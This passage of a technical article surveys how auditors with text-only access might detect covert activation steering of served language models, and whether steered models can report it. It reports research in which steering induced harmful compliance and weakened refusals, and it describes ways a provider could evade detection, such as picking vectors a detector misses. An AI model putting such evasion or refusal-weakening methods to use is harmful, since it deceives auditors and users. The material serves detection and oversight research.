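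Researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. Then they ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests, averaged the differences between their activations, and added the result to the original model. The steered model began to comply with harmful requests unrelated to code, such as requests for disinformation.

In tests by Cao and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers rose and then fell as steering got stronger. They counted an answer only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. On one set of 313 harmful requests, the rate was 0.32% at a strength of 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero reflects a loss of coherence rather than a return to safety, since average coherence had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100 and only four answers were coherent enough to count. An auditor who measured only the rate of harmful answers would have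 seen almost no difference between the weakest and strongest steering.

The steered model also gave fewer clues about where its behaviour came from. Harmful answers from the fine-tuned copy often contained unrequested code, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of such content. The steered model's harmful answers scored 11, so a reader would have been less likely to connect them with programming.

A vector that Cao and colleagues built from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase. But they cite experiments by Korznikov and others in which even random vectors could weaken a model's refusals, and work by Xiong and others in which steering towards output formats such as JSON made the model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety training. An unexpected drop in refusals could therefore be a side effect of steering for a purpose unrelated to safety.

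### Why no single strength makes steering visible

The same strength can affect two prompts very differently. When Louapre asked his model "Who are you?" at a strength of 8, it described itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. The theory predicts such differences, because the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on how likely all the words were before steering.

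It is hard to predict which prompts steering will affect most. In tests reported on the blog AI Weirdness, Louapre's model brought up the tower most on open-ended requests, such as one for funny pickup lines. These requests allow many continuations, so weak steering can change which one the model produces. But a request for business ideas, which is also open-ended, needed stronger steering than the question about identity.

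Concepts also differ in how easily they can be steered. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested 38 sets of questions on six models. They measured how quickly a model's preference between two answers shifted as the strength rose, and compared this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

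Here μ is the steering vector, the difference between the two groups' average activations. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. This is probably because a vector computed from well-separated groups is closer to the direction the model uses. In an artificial dataset where the true direction was known, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the vector recovered that direction.

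Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and did not test fluency, so their result does not show whether an easily steered concept is also easier to spot in ordinary text. Braun notes that even for a single concept, a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. An auditor who tried only a few prompts could easily choose ones that steering barely affects.

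The effect of a given steering strength also varies between models, and not only because their residual vectors have different lengths. Cao and colleagues applied their method to several models at a nominal strength of 3, choosing the layers separately for each. The rate of harmful answers was 11% for a Gemma model, 20% for a Llama model and 58% for an older Qwen model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares pretrained and fine-tuned models when both are steered away from social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in the pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Commercial chatbots are fine-tuned, so tests on pretrained models may be a poor guide to what their users would see.

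*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) also reproduced basic feature steering on Llama 3.1 but urges "major caution" about claims that the method lets people understand and control models. In Anthropic's evaluation, features shared a range of steering strengths within which the model kept its knowledge. The limits of that range mark where damage begins, but within it some features changed answers by 50% while others had almost no effect.

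### Which signs are specific to steering?

A software bug, badly compressed weights or poor sampling settings can also cause repetition, incoherence and lost knowledge. The content of the broken text may be more informative. If a model is steered so strongly that its output no longer depends on the input, unrelated prompts should produce the same few tokens, and those tokens should be related to the steered concept, as "E" was to "Eiffel". A model stuck in an ordinary loop is more likely to repeat a phrase from what it was just writing. However, few providers would keep serving a model that produces such broken text.

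The subtler signs are not specific to steering either. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that prompts and steering had comparable side effects on answers about abortion and immigration. Fine-tuning can also cause broad misbehaviour. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered text only with unsteered text, so their results don't rule out that a hidden prompt might change the style in similar ways.

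Fixation on a topic is better evidence of a deliberate intervention, because a random fault would not be expected to favour one landmark. But Louapre's system prompt produced more references to the tower than steering did, and in better prose. Louapre thought the prompted model mentioned the tower as if to meet a requirement, without working it naturally into the answer. This is one person's impression, and a better-written prompt might remove the difference.

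A mixture of fixation and breakdown would be stronger evidence of steering. At a strength of 11, Louapre's model gave a readable answer featuring the tower to one prompt and gibberish to another. A hidden instruction to mention the tower would not normally make a model incoherent when someone asks who it is. An auditor who saw this mixture would have some reason to suspect steering, though a prompted model with an unrelated fault could look the same. The absence of the mixture would be only weak evidence against steering, as Golden Gate Claude showed.

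## How can off-topic mentions of a concept be measured?

An auditor with text-only access can measure a served model's fixation on a concept by asking it and a reference model the same unrelated questions and comparing how often each mentions the concept. Careless choices at any step can hide a real difference or create a false one.

### Choosing prompts and collecting answers

The prompts should cover many subjects, such as cooking, tax, programming and bereavement, because which ones steering will affect most is hard to predict. They should also look like ordinary requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that a provider could detect suspicious-looking prompts and reroute them.

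Some prompts can bring up the concept without steering. For example, any model asked for a weekend itinerary in San Francisco may mention the Golden Gate Bridge. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a study of 150 concepts and 50 prompts, excludes pairs in which the prompt and the concept already go together without steering. An auditor should exclude such prompts before the main comparison, by reading them and trying them on the reference model. If the auditor instead dropped every prompt on which the reference model mentioned a bridge during the main comparison, that model's intrusion rate would be forced to zero, and even an unsteered service would look suspicious.

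Both models must receive exactly the same text, because a trivial change in wording can shift the answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two trivially different wordings. The model answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time with one wording and 94.8% with the other.

The sampling settings need to match too, especially the maximum length, because longer answers have more chances to mention a bridge, and the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Some services ignore the settings a customer requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 36 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) by sending 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and comparing the answers. Six of the endpoints ignored the temperature. It also helps to query both models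 over the same period in random order, so that an update partway through doesn't affect only one of them.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest scoring method is to count words from a list. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but a list for bridges would miss an answer about fog and tolls and would count dental bridges and "bridging the gap". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rare case of a company counting stray words in its own service. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, a distinction that a word list alone could not have made.

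Another method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor compares the vector of each answer with the vector of a description of the concept. This can catch paraphrases, but one sentence about the concept barely changes the vector of a long answer, so scoring each sentence separately works better.

The most flexible method is to have a language model judge each answer. The auditor has to decide what counts as a mention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues counted any word related to the concept as a mention. This rule would catch the fog and the tolls, but it would also raise the reference model's rate. The human raters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used a graded scale that separated a passing mention from no mention, and they were told to ignore whether the concept belonged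 in the answer. Whether it belongs matters a great deal in an audit, so the judge should see the prompt along with the answer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) adds the prompt to an earlier method that used only answers, because a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" can mean opposite things after different questions. The judge should not know which model wrote the answer.

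People should then label a sample of the answers so that the auditor can measure the judge's errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when mentions are rare. A judge that never reported a bridge would be right about 97% of the answers from a model that mentions bridges 3% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns of the same problem with judges that accept most answers as correct. The auditor needs two separate figures: sensitivity, the share of real mentions the judge catches, and specificity, the share of other answers it correctly passes over. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to correct the measured rate with a formula from 1978:

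true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If it labels 3.67% of served answers as mentioning bridges, the corrected rate is (0.0367 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 3%. The correction works only if the labelled sample resembles the answers being scored. A steered model may mention the concept less directly than the reference model does, so the sample should include answers from both.

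### How many answers are enough?

Suppose that bridges appear in 0.5% of the reference model's answers and 3% of the served model's. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power) at 80%. The required sample is about 430 answers from each model. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

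A typical audit of this size would find 2 mentions in the reference answers and 13 in the served ones. If the two models had the same rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the served model mentions bridges more often but can't say whether the increase is slight or large.

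This interval comes from a method designed for small counts. The usual textbook method assumes that errors follow a bell curve and gives 0.8 to 4.3 points, which understates how large the difference could be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even with 430 answers, two mentions are very few for the bell-curve approximation.

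The auditor can use a small sample because the reference model's rate is low. If the prompts led to mentions of bridges often enough to raise the two rates to 2% and 4.5%, the auditor would need about 790 answers from each model to detect the same 2.5-point difference. An imperfect judge also increases the required sample. With the error rates above, the measured rates would be about 1.4% and 3.7%, and the auditor would again need about 790 answers from each model. The correction formula removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision.

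These figures all assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt usually are not. If a prompt about road trips tends to elicit mentions of bridges, ten answers to it may all mention them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. If the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation.

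Suppose an auditor collects 10 answers to each of 43 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.2. The variance of the estimated mention rate is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for independent answers, so the 430 answers give about as much information as 154 independent ones. The auditor can avoid most of this loss by asking 430 different prompts once each. Repeated answers still help show whether a few prompts produced most of the mentions. *evalci* calculates a confidence interval from repeated answers by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers.

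### Where the reference comes from

An audit can show that two models differ, but what the difference means depends on the reference.

| Reference | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Earlier answers from the same service | Any later update to the weights, hidden prompt, filters or sampling |
| The same published weights run elsewhere | Compressed weights, different software, sampling defaults or a hidden prompt |
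| A sibling model | Different training, as well as any difference in how the provider serves it |

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins show how badly an ordinary update can confound a comparison with earlier answers. OpenAI compared traffic before and after a new model's launch and traced the increase to training. The hidden prompt also mattered, because users could select a "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt. According to OpenAI, this personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per answer in the rest of the service. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from the company's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality and 64% with the default one, but fell with two others. An auditor who compared old answers from one personality with new answers from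 another could have found a rise or a fall depending on which personalities they chose.

Earlier answers are also useless as a baseline if the provider has steered the model ever since its release, because the old and new answers would contain the same excess mentions of bridges.

Published weights avoid this problem, but an honest provider may serve the model differently from the auditor. Mei and colleagues found that one model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. When their test did not count such penalties as honest variation, it wrongly flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits on short answers. The auditor should therefore measure the intrusion rate under several reasonable settings and treat the spread as normal variation.

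A sibling model is the weakest reference because even models from the same provider can answer differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) estimated how far apart 13 models' answers were. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4 were not. The provider may also have steered the sibling.

An auditor with no better reference can compare how often different concepts appear in the served model's output. If bridges appear ten times as often as tunnels, towers and dams, and several sibling models don't show the same pattern, a general difference in style is an unlikely explanation, though a training quirk like the goblins could still be the cause.

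### When the concept is unknown

An auditor with no particular concept in mind could check thousands. With 5,000 concepts and a 5% false positive rate for each, even two identical models would produce about 250 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each concept is tested at the 0.001% level. In the bridge example, this raises the sample needed from about 430 answers per model to about 1,500, a modest increase for a search of 5,000 concepts. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported differences that are false.

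The auditor also needs a list of candidate concepts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gets one by running the answers through a separate "reader" model that has a sparse autoencoder. It calculates the share of each model's answers that activate each feature, then ranks the features by the difference between models. This needs no access to the served model's activations, because the reader model processes only the finished text. In the paper's tests, the method found larger differences at lower cost than asking a language model to describe them. *Simple LLM Baselines* disputes this advantage.

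A language model can also propose the concepts, if the auditor tests them on new answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts, grouped by subject, to the original and modified models. For each group, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model, not told which model wrote each answer, then scores answers to other prompts from the group for how well they fit that difference. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

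The researchers tested the method by using hidden instructions to give a Gemini model 36 personas, one at a time, and running the search four times for each. Every search identified the persona from at least one group of prompts about something else. On average, 65% of those groups revealed it. Most of the other groups still produced a statistically valid difference, but it typically described a related, vaguer trait. An auditor could therefore establish that a model had changed and still misname the concept. A persona set by an instruction may also be easier to find than a concept that appears in 3% of answers.

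Searches without this kind of check are unreliable. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several searches in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. They report that about 40% to 95% of the patterns these searches found were not real.

Their first remedy spends half of the queries on searching and the other half on testing what the search found. It expresses the evidence for each pattern as an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. The auditor reports the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

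k · E₍ₖ₎ / K ≥ 1 / α

Here E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value, K is the maximum number of candidates, chosen in advance, and α is the permitted false discovery rate. With 5,000 candidates and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 50,000, but ten findings need only 5,000 each. The guarantee holds even if the candidates overlap, as "bridges" and "San Francisco" do.

This brought the false discovery rate down to around the target of 0.1, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. Madras and colleagues also developed DISCO, which uses the number of patterns actually tested and recovered more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

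### Comparing the whole output

An auditor can also skip individual concepts and test whether the two models' answers come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues collect several answers to each prompt from both models and compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they have the same token. Their statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

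MMD = average similarity between two served answers + average similarity between two reference answers − 2 × average similarity between a served and a reference answer

If the models are the same, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To decide whether a result is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "served" and "reference" many times and recalculate it after each shuffle.

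In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models with compressed weights or with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the published weights, for less than $1 per audit.

None of these experiments involved steering. A concept that appears in 3% of answers would probably change the statistic very little, because most pairs of answers would be unaffected. But if weak steering slightly changed the word choice in every answer, those changes might add up to a detectable difference, even if the model never mentioned the concept. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to a model's choice of tools, which steering might affect without changing the visible text much.

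*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) lists control vectors, another name for steering vectors, among the changes a provider could make silently. The paper compares simple properties of the text, such as sentiment, word count and perplexity. Its experiments used mixtures of text from two OpenAI models, not steered text. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the perplexity test missed a one-percentage-point change in the mixture but detected a four-point change. A test for any difference can therefore need far more text than a count of one suspected concept.

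Later tests also try to allow for the different ways in which honest providers serve a model. Mei and colleagues score each served answer with a local copy of the claimed model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, s measures how improbable the token is under the local copy, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of s expected if the local copy had written the answer. A large z means the local copy would have been unlikely to write the answer. The test then finds the single temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, to account for changes that affect all the answers together. It flags the endpoint if too many answers still have a z above 3.

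With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model secretly wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues had no power in the main short-answer settings after Mei and colleagues calibrated them for the same honest variations. But on long answers, the new test almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the claimed model, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

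It is unclear how well this test would detect steering. Constant steering affects every answer, so adjusting the temperature might absorb part of the effect. However, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the test flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, so it can detect some changes that affect every answer.

With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in any of these tests. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the auditor sets a tolerance and looks only for larger changes. The auditor scores every answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and updates the evidence after each batch. The auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the false positive rate. With the tolerance at zero and at most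 2,000 answers, the test caught nearly 80% of even the least altered versions of a Llama model with its safety training removed, while false positives stayed below 5%. An auditor could use the same procedure to score mentions of bridges, and set the tolerance to the variation found among honest hosts of the same model.

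## Can a steered model tell that it is being steered?

Some language models can sometimes report that someone has altered their activations, even before they have written anything odd. In the best-known experiments, the most capable models did this about one time in five, after a prompt that explained steering. So if an outsider asks a served model whether its provider is steering it, a "no" reveals very little. A "yes" is more informative, but how much more depends on how often unsteered models also answer yes and on what else could have caused that answer.

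### Two ways a model could find out

A steered model may remark that something is wrong after reading its own odd text, as Golden Gate Claude probably did. Such a remark is little help to an auditor, who can read the same text. A report would be more useful if it came before any text that could reveal the steering, because the model would have to be using information the auditor can't see.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) makes internality a condition for introspection. This means that the altered state must influence the model's report by a route inside the model, without passing through text the model has already produced. The report must also be more than the model producing the steered word. If steering makes the word "love" likely, a model asked what it is thinking about may answer "love" for that reason alone. A "yes" is harder to explain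 away when the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thought, because there is no obvious reason why steering towards love would make the word "yes" more likely.

### Models that correct themselves in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often steered models detect odd text in their own output. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday things while amplifying a feature unrelated to the question. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. They used a second language model to find explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and to grade the text before and after.

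The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. About half of these restarts improved the answer, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of theirs. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. In one case, the model began a lesson on probability by listing standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation with a stray reference to a law of optics.

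Since unsteered models never restarted in these tests, a restart is a useful sign of steering. At a rate of 7.4%, an auditor would need about 40 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But that rate depends on tuning the steering strength separately for each feature. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every feature, the rate peaked at 2.7%, which would require about 110 answers. The rate was lower at weaker and stronger settings, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering prevents the model from recovering.

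The restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer attempted to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. A steered model given such a beginning attempted this only 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those attempts. The model therefore doesn't need access to its altered activations to detect the problem, and steering makes it less likely to react. Staying on topic after a restart may involve something more, since recent on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement.

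An auditor can make restarts more common by asking for them. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate in Llama 3.3 70B from 7.4% to 31.7%. The unsteered comparison has to include the same instruction, because the instruction may also lead a normal model to write restart phrases. A provider could make restarts less common by suppressing features involved in self-correction. Holding at zero 26 features that the researchers had linked to self-correction cut the rate from 7.4% to 5.5%.

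### Reports that come before any revealing text

Lindsey tested for the second kind of report with a method called concept injection. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations on a request to talk about the word and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. In each trial, he asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The steering started just before the question and continued through the answer.

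An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, and only then named the injected concept. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Across 100 trials without an injection, the production versions of the Claude models never claimed to detect one, but some versions trained to avoid refusals often did.

The failures show why it matters whether the model reports an injection before or after it mentions the concept. With a vector for "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then mentioned amphitheaters, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. A person could have reached the same conclusion by reading the model's output. With a vector for "ocean", the model denied an injection and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer and the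 model no longer reported anything useful.

Two further tests addressed simpler explanations. The first checked whether steering makes a model say yes to everything. The same vectors didn't increase the rate of "yes" to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The second checked whether the model claims an injection because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. When Lindsey allowed it to talk about any concept after answering no, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

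The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, steering raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. A customer who asks a chatbot whether it feels normal is running roughly this much weaker test.

### What makes a correct report possible

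In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in open models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used nearly the same prompt with 500 concepts. At their main setting, the model reported an injection in about 39% of steered trials and in none of the unsteered ones. The detection rate varied widely between concepts; it was 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments".

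The researchers traced the reports to two groups of features. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has disturbed the model. "Evidence carriers" in layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the top gates in the steered model to their values from unsteered runs, this restored the default "no", and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

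Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered a report in both directions 23.3% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that the model reports steering only because some vectors happen to point towards "yes". If that were so, the difference might trigger a report in one direction but never in both.

Reporting also depends on training unrelated to steering. Before chat training, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a different model whose intermediate versions are public, the ability to detect injections appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training to refuse requests seems to hide this ability. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection at a lower injection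 strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from zero to 7.3%. A single vector that Macar and colleagues trained to improve reporting increased detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives.

### A signal that the model does not report

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) asked a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters about steering after it had been turned off. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance. The steering therefore couldn't change the text, and the only evidence of it available to the model was in the intermediate results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one.

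By default, the average probability of a "yes" answer across nine concepts was 0.2% without steering and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. The probability rose to 39.9% with steering, but only to 0.8% without it.

Even when the model's answer was "no," its layers contained information about the steering that an auditor reading only the answers would miss. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into token probabilities as if no further layers followed. After steering, "yes" became much more likely in layers close to the end, but the last two or three layers suppressed it.

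A prompt that helps one model detect steering can make another worse at it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on steered and unsteered trials, from 75.2% to 37.9%. In the Qwen model, meaningless filler text of the same length worked best when combined with a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient, reaching 84%. An outsider testing a closed model couldn't find out which prompt to use without a version known to be steered.

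In some trials, the researchers told the Qwen model that they had fine-tuned its weights and asked if it could detect the fine-tuning, when they had actually steered it as before. With the explanatory document, the model's balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when the prompt described the intervention correctly. A model that answers yes to a question about fine-tuning may therefore be responding to steering, and may accept fine-tuning as the cause just because the question mentioned it.

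### Training a model to detect steering

The highest detection rates come from fine-tuning models for the task. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect injected concepts, using 500 concepts as well as examples with random noise or no injection. On 121 new concepts, the best model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false positives on unaltered inputs. Before training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections.

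The trained models mainly detect vectors similar to the ones they were trained on. When Rivera and Africa calculated vectors for the same concepts by other methods, a Gemma model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. A provider that knew how an auditor's detector had been trained could therefore choose vectors that the detector would probably miss.

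Being able to detect steering did not help the models resist it. In one test, vectors pushed five models towards a chosen wrong answer to a factual question. All five gave that answer more often after detection training, and the Gemma model's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, which a reader could have noticed, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer.

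The fine-tuning also damaged the models in other ways. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. Making the fine-tuning changes slightly smaller restored some of this performance, and the model could still detect steering. Even without steering, the Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Few providers would accept these side effects, though a better training method might avoid them.

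### Is the model reporting steering or just something unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the objection that matters most for attribution. In Lindsey's trials, models were in an unusual state only when they were steered, and always when they were. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would therefore score the same as one that could detect changes to its activations.

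To test whether models could distinguish steering from prompting, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also frequently described the prompted obsession as an injected thought. When "manipulated by text" was offered as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompting from steering. The Llama model tended to choose activation steering, while the Qwen model tended to choose no intervention.

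The circuit in Gemma shows that the reports depend on more than a bias towards "yes", but it doesn't answer this objection, because features that respond to many kinds of disturbance could also respond to a strange prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave open whether the signal in their model would distinguish steering from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues think that training could probably teach models to tell them apart. Until someone demonstrates this, an auditor might also get a report of steering from an unsteered model whose hidden prompt tells it to talk about bridges.

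*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that a general push towards "yes" can fully explain apparent success on yes-or-no questions about injections. It also reports that, when the injection was in an early layer, a small Llama model could identify which of ten sentences had been disturbed far more often than chance. This is better evidence of real access to internal states, because a bias towards "yes" can't pick out a sentence. But the test wouldn't work against a provider that steers every token, because there would be no undisturbed sentences for comparison.

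In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran a larger replication with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, average detection rates among coherent answers reached 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. They also asked questions that should always get a "no". At one setting, in 29% of answers, the steered Qwen model said that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

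At the layers where the models did best, they still reported their own injections more often than they gave any of these false answers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. They could analyze only those layers because they had chosen where to inject. An outsider doesn't know which layer a provider steers, and so can't tell whether a "yes" comes from a layer where that answer is evidence of steering.

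Models are even less reliable at naming the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong specific concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones often came later. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, the model detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the steering was in later layers. This suggests that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that continued steering then makes it mention the concept.

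If so, when the model correctly names the steered concept, it is mostly just mentioning it off-topic again. An auditor who has already found that a service mentions bridges too often shouldn't treat "I detect an injected thought about bridges" as independent confirmation that bridges are the steered concept.

### How much should a report change an auditor's mind?

Suppose that a steered model reports steering 20% of the time, an unsteered one does so 1% of the time, and 1% of services are covertly steered. The probability that a service is steered, given a report, is

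P = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and π is the probability of steering before the test. Out of 10,000 services, 100 are steered and 20 of those produce a report. Of the other 9,900, 99 also produce one. Only 20 of the 119 reports are correct, so a report means about a 17% chance of steering. A denial lowers the chance from 1% to 0.8%, which is hardly any change.

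The assumed false positive rate is plausible even though many of the experiments found no false positives, because the tests were small. Finding none in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 trials of one model and 50 of the other, which is compatible with rates of up to about 10% and 6%. At a false positive rate of 3%, a report of steering in the example would mean only a 6% chance that the model was being steered.

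Raising the detection rate doesn't help if false positives rise with it. The table applies the same formula, with the same 1% starting probability, to rates from the experiments.

| Test | "Yes" when steered | "Yes" when unsteered | Chance of steering after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 1% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked if anything is unusual (Lindsey) | 42% | 20% | 2.1% |
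| Gemma 3 27B with the refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 32B with the explanatory document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 39.9% | 0.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 32B fine-tuned to detect steering (Rivera and Africa) | 95.5% | 1% (assumed) | 49.1% |

These figures are optimistic about how well a model would detect covert steering. The researchers chose layers and steering strengths that worked well, and they compared steered models with ordinary ones, not with models given a strange hidden prompt. The main tests also left part of the conversation unsteered, often the explanation at the start. The contrast may have helped the model notice the steering, and a provider that steers every token would remove that contrast.

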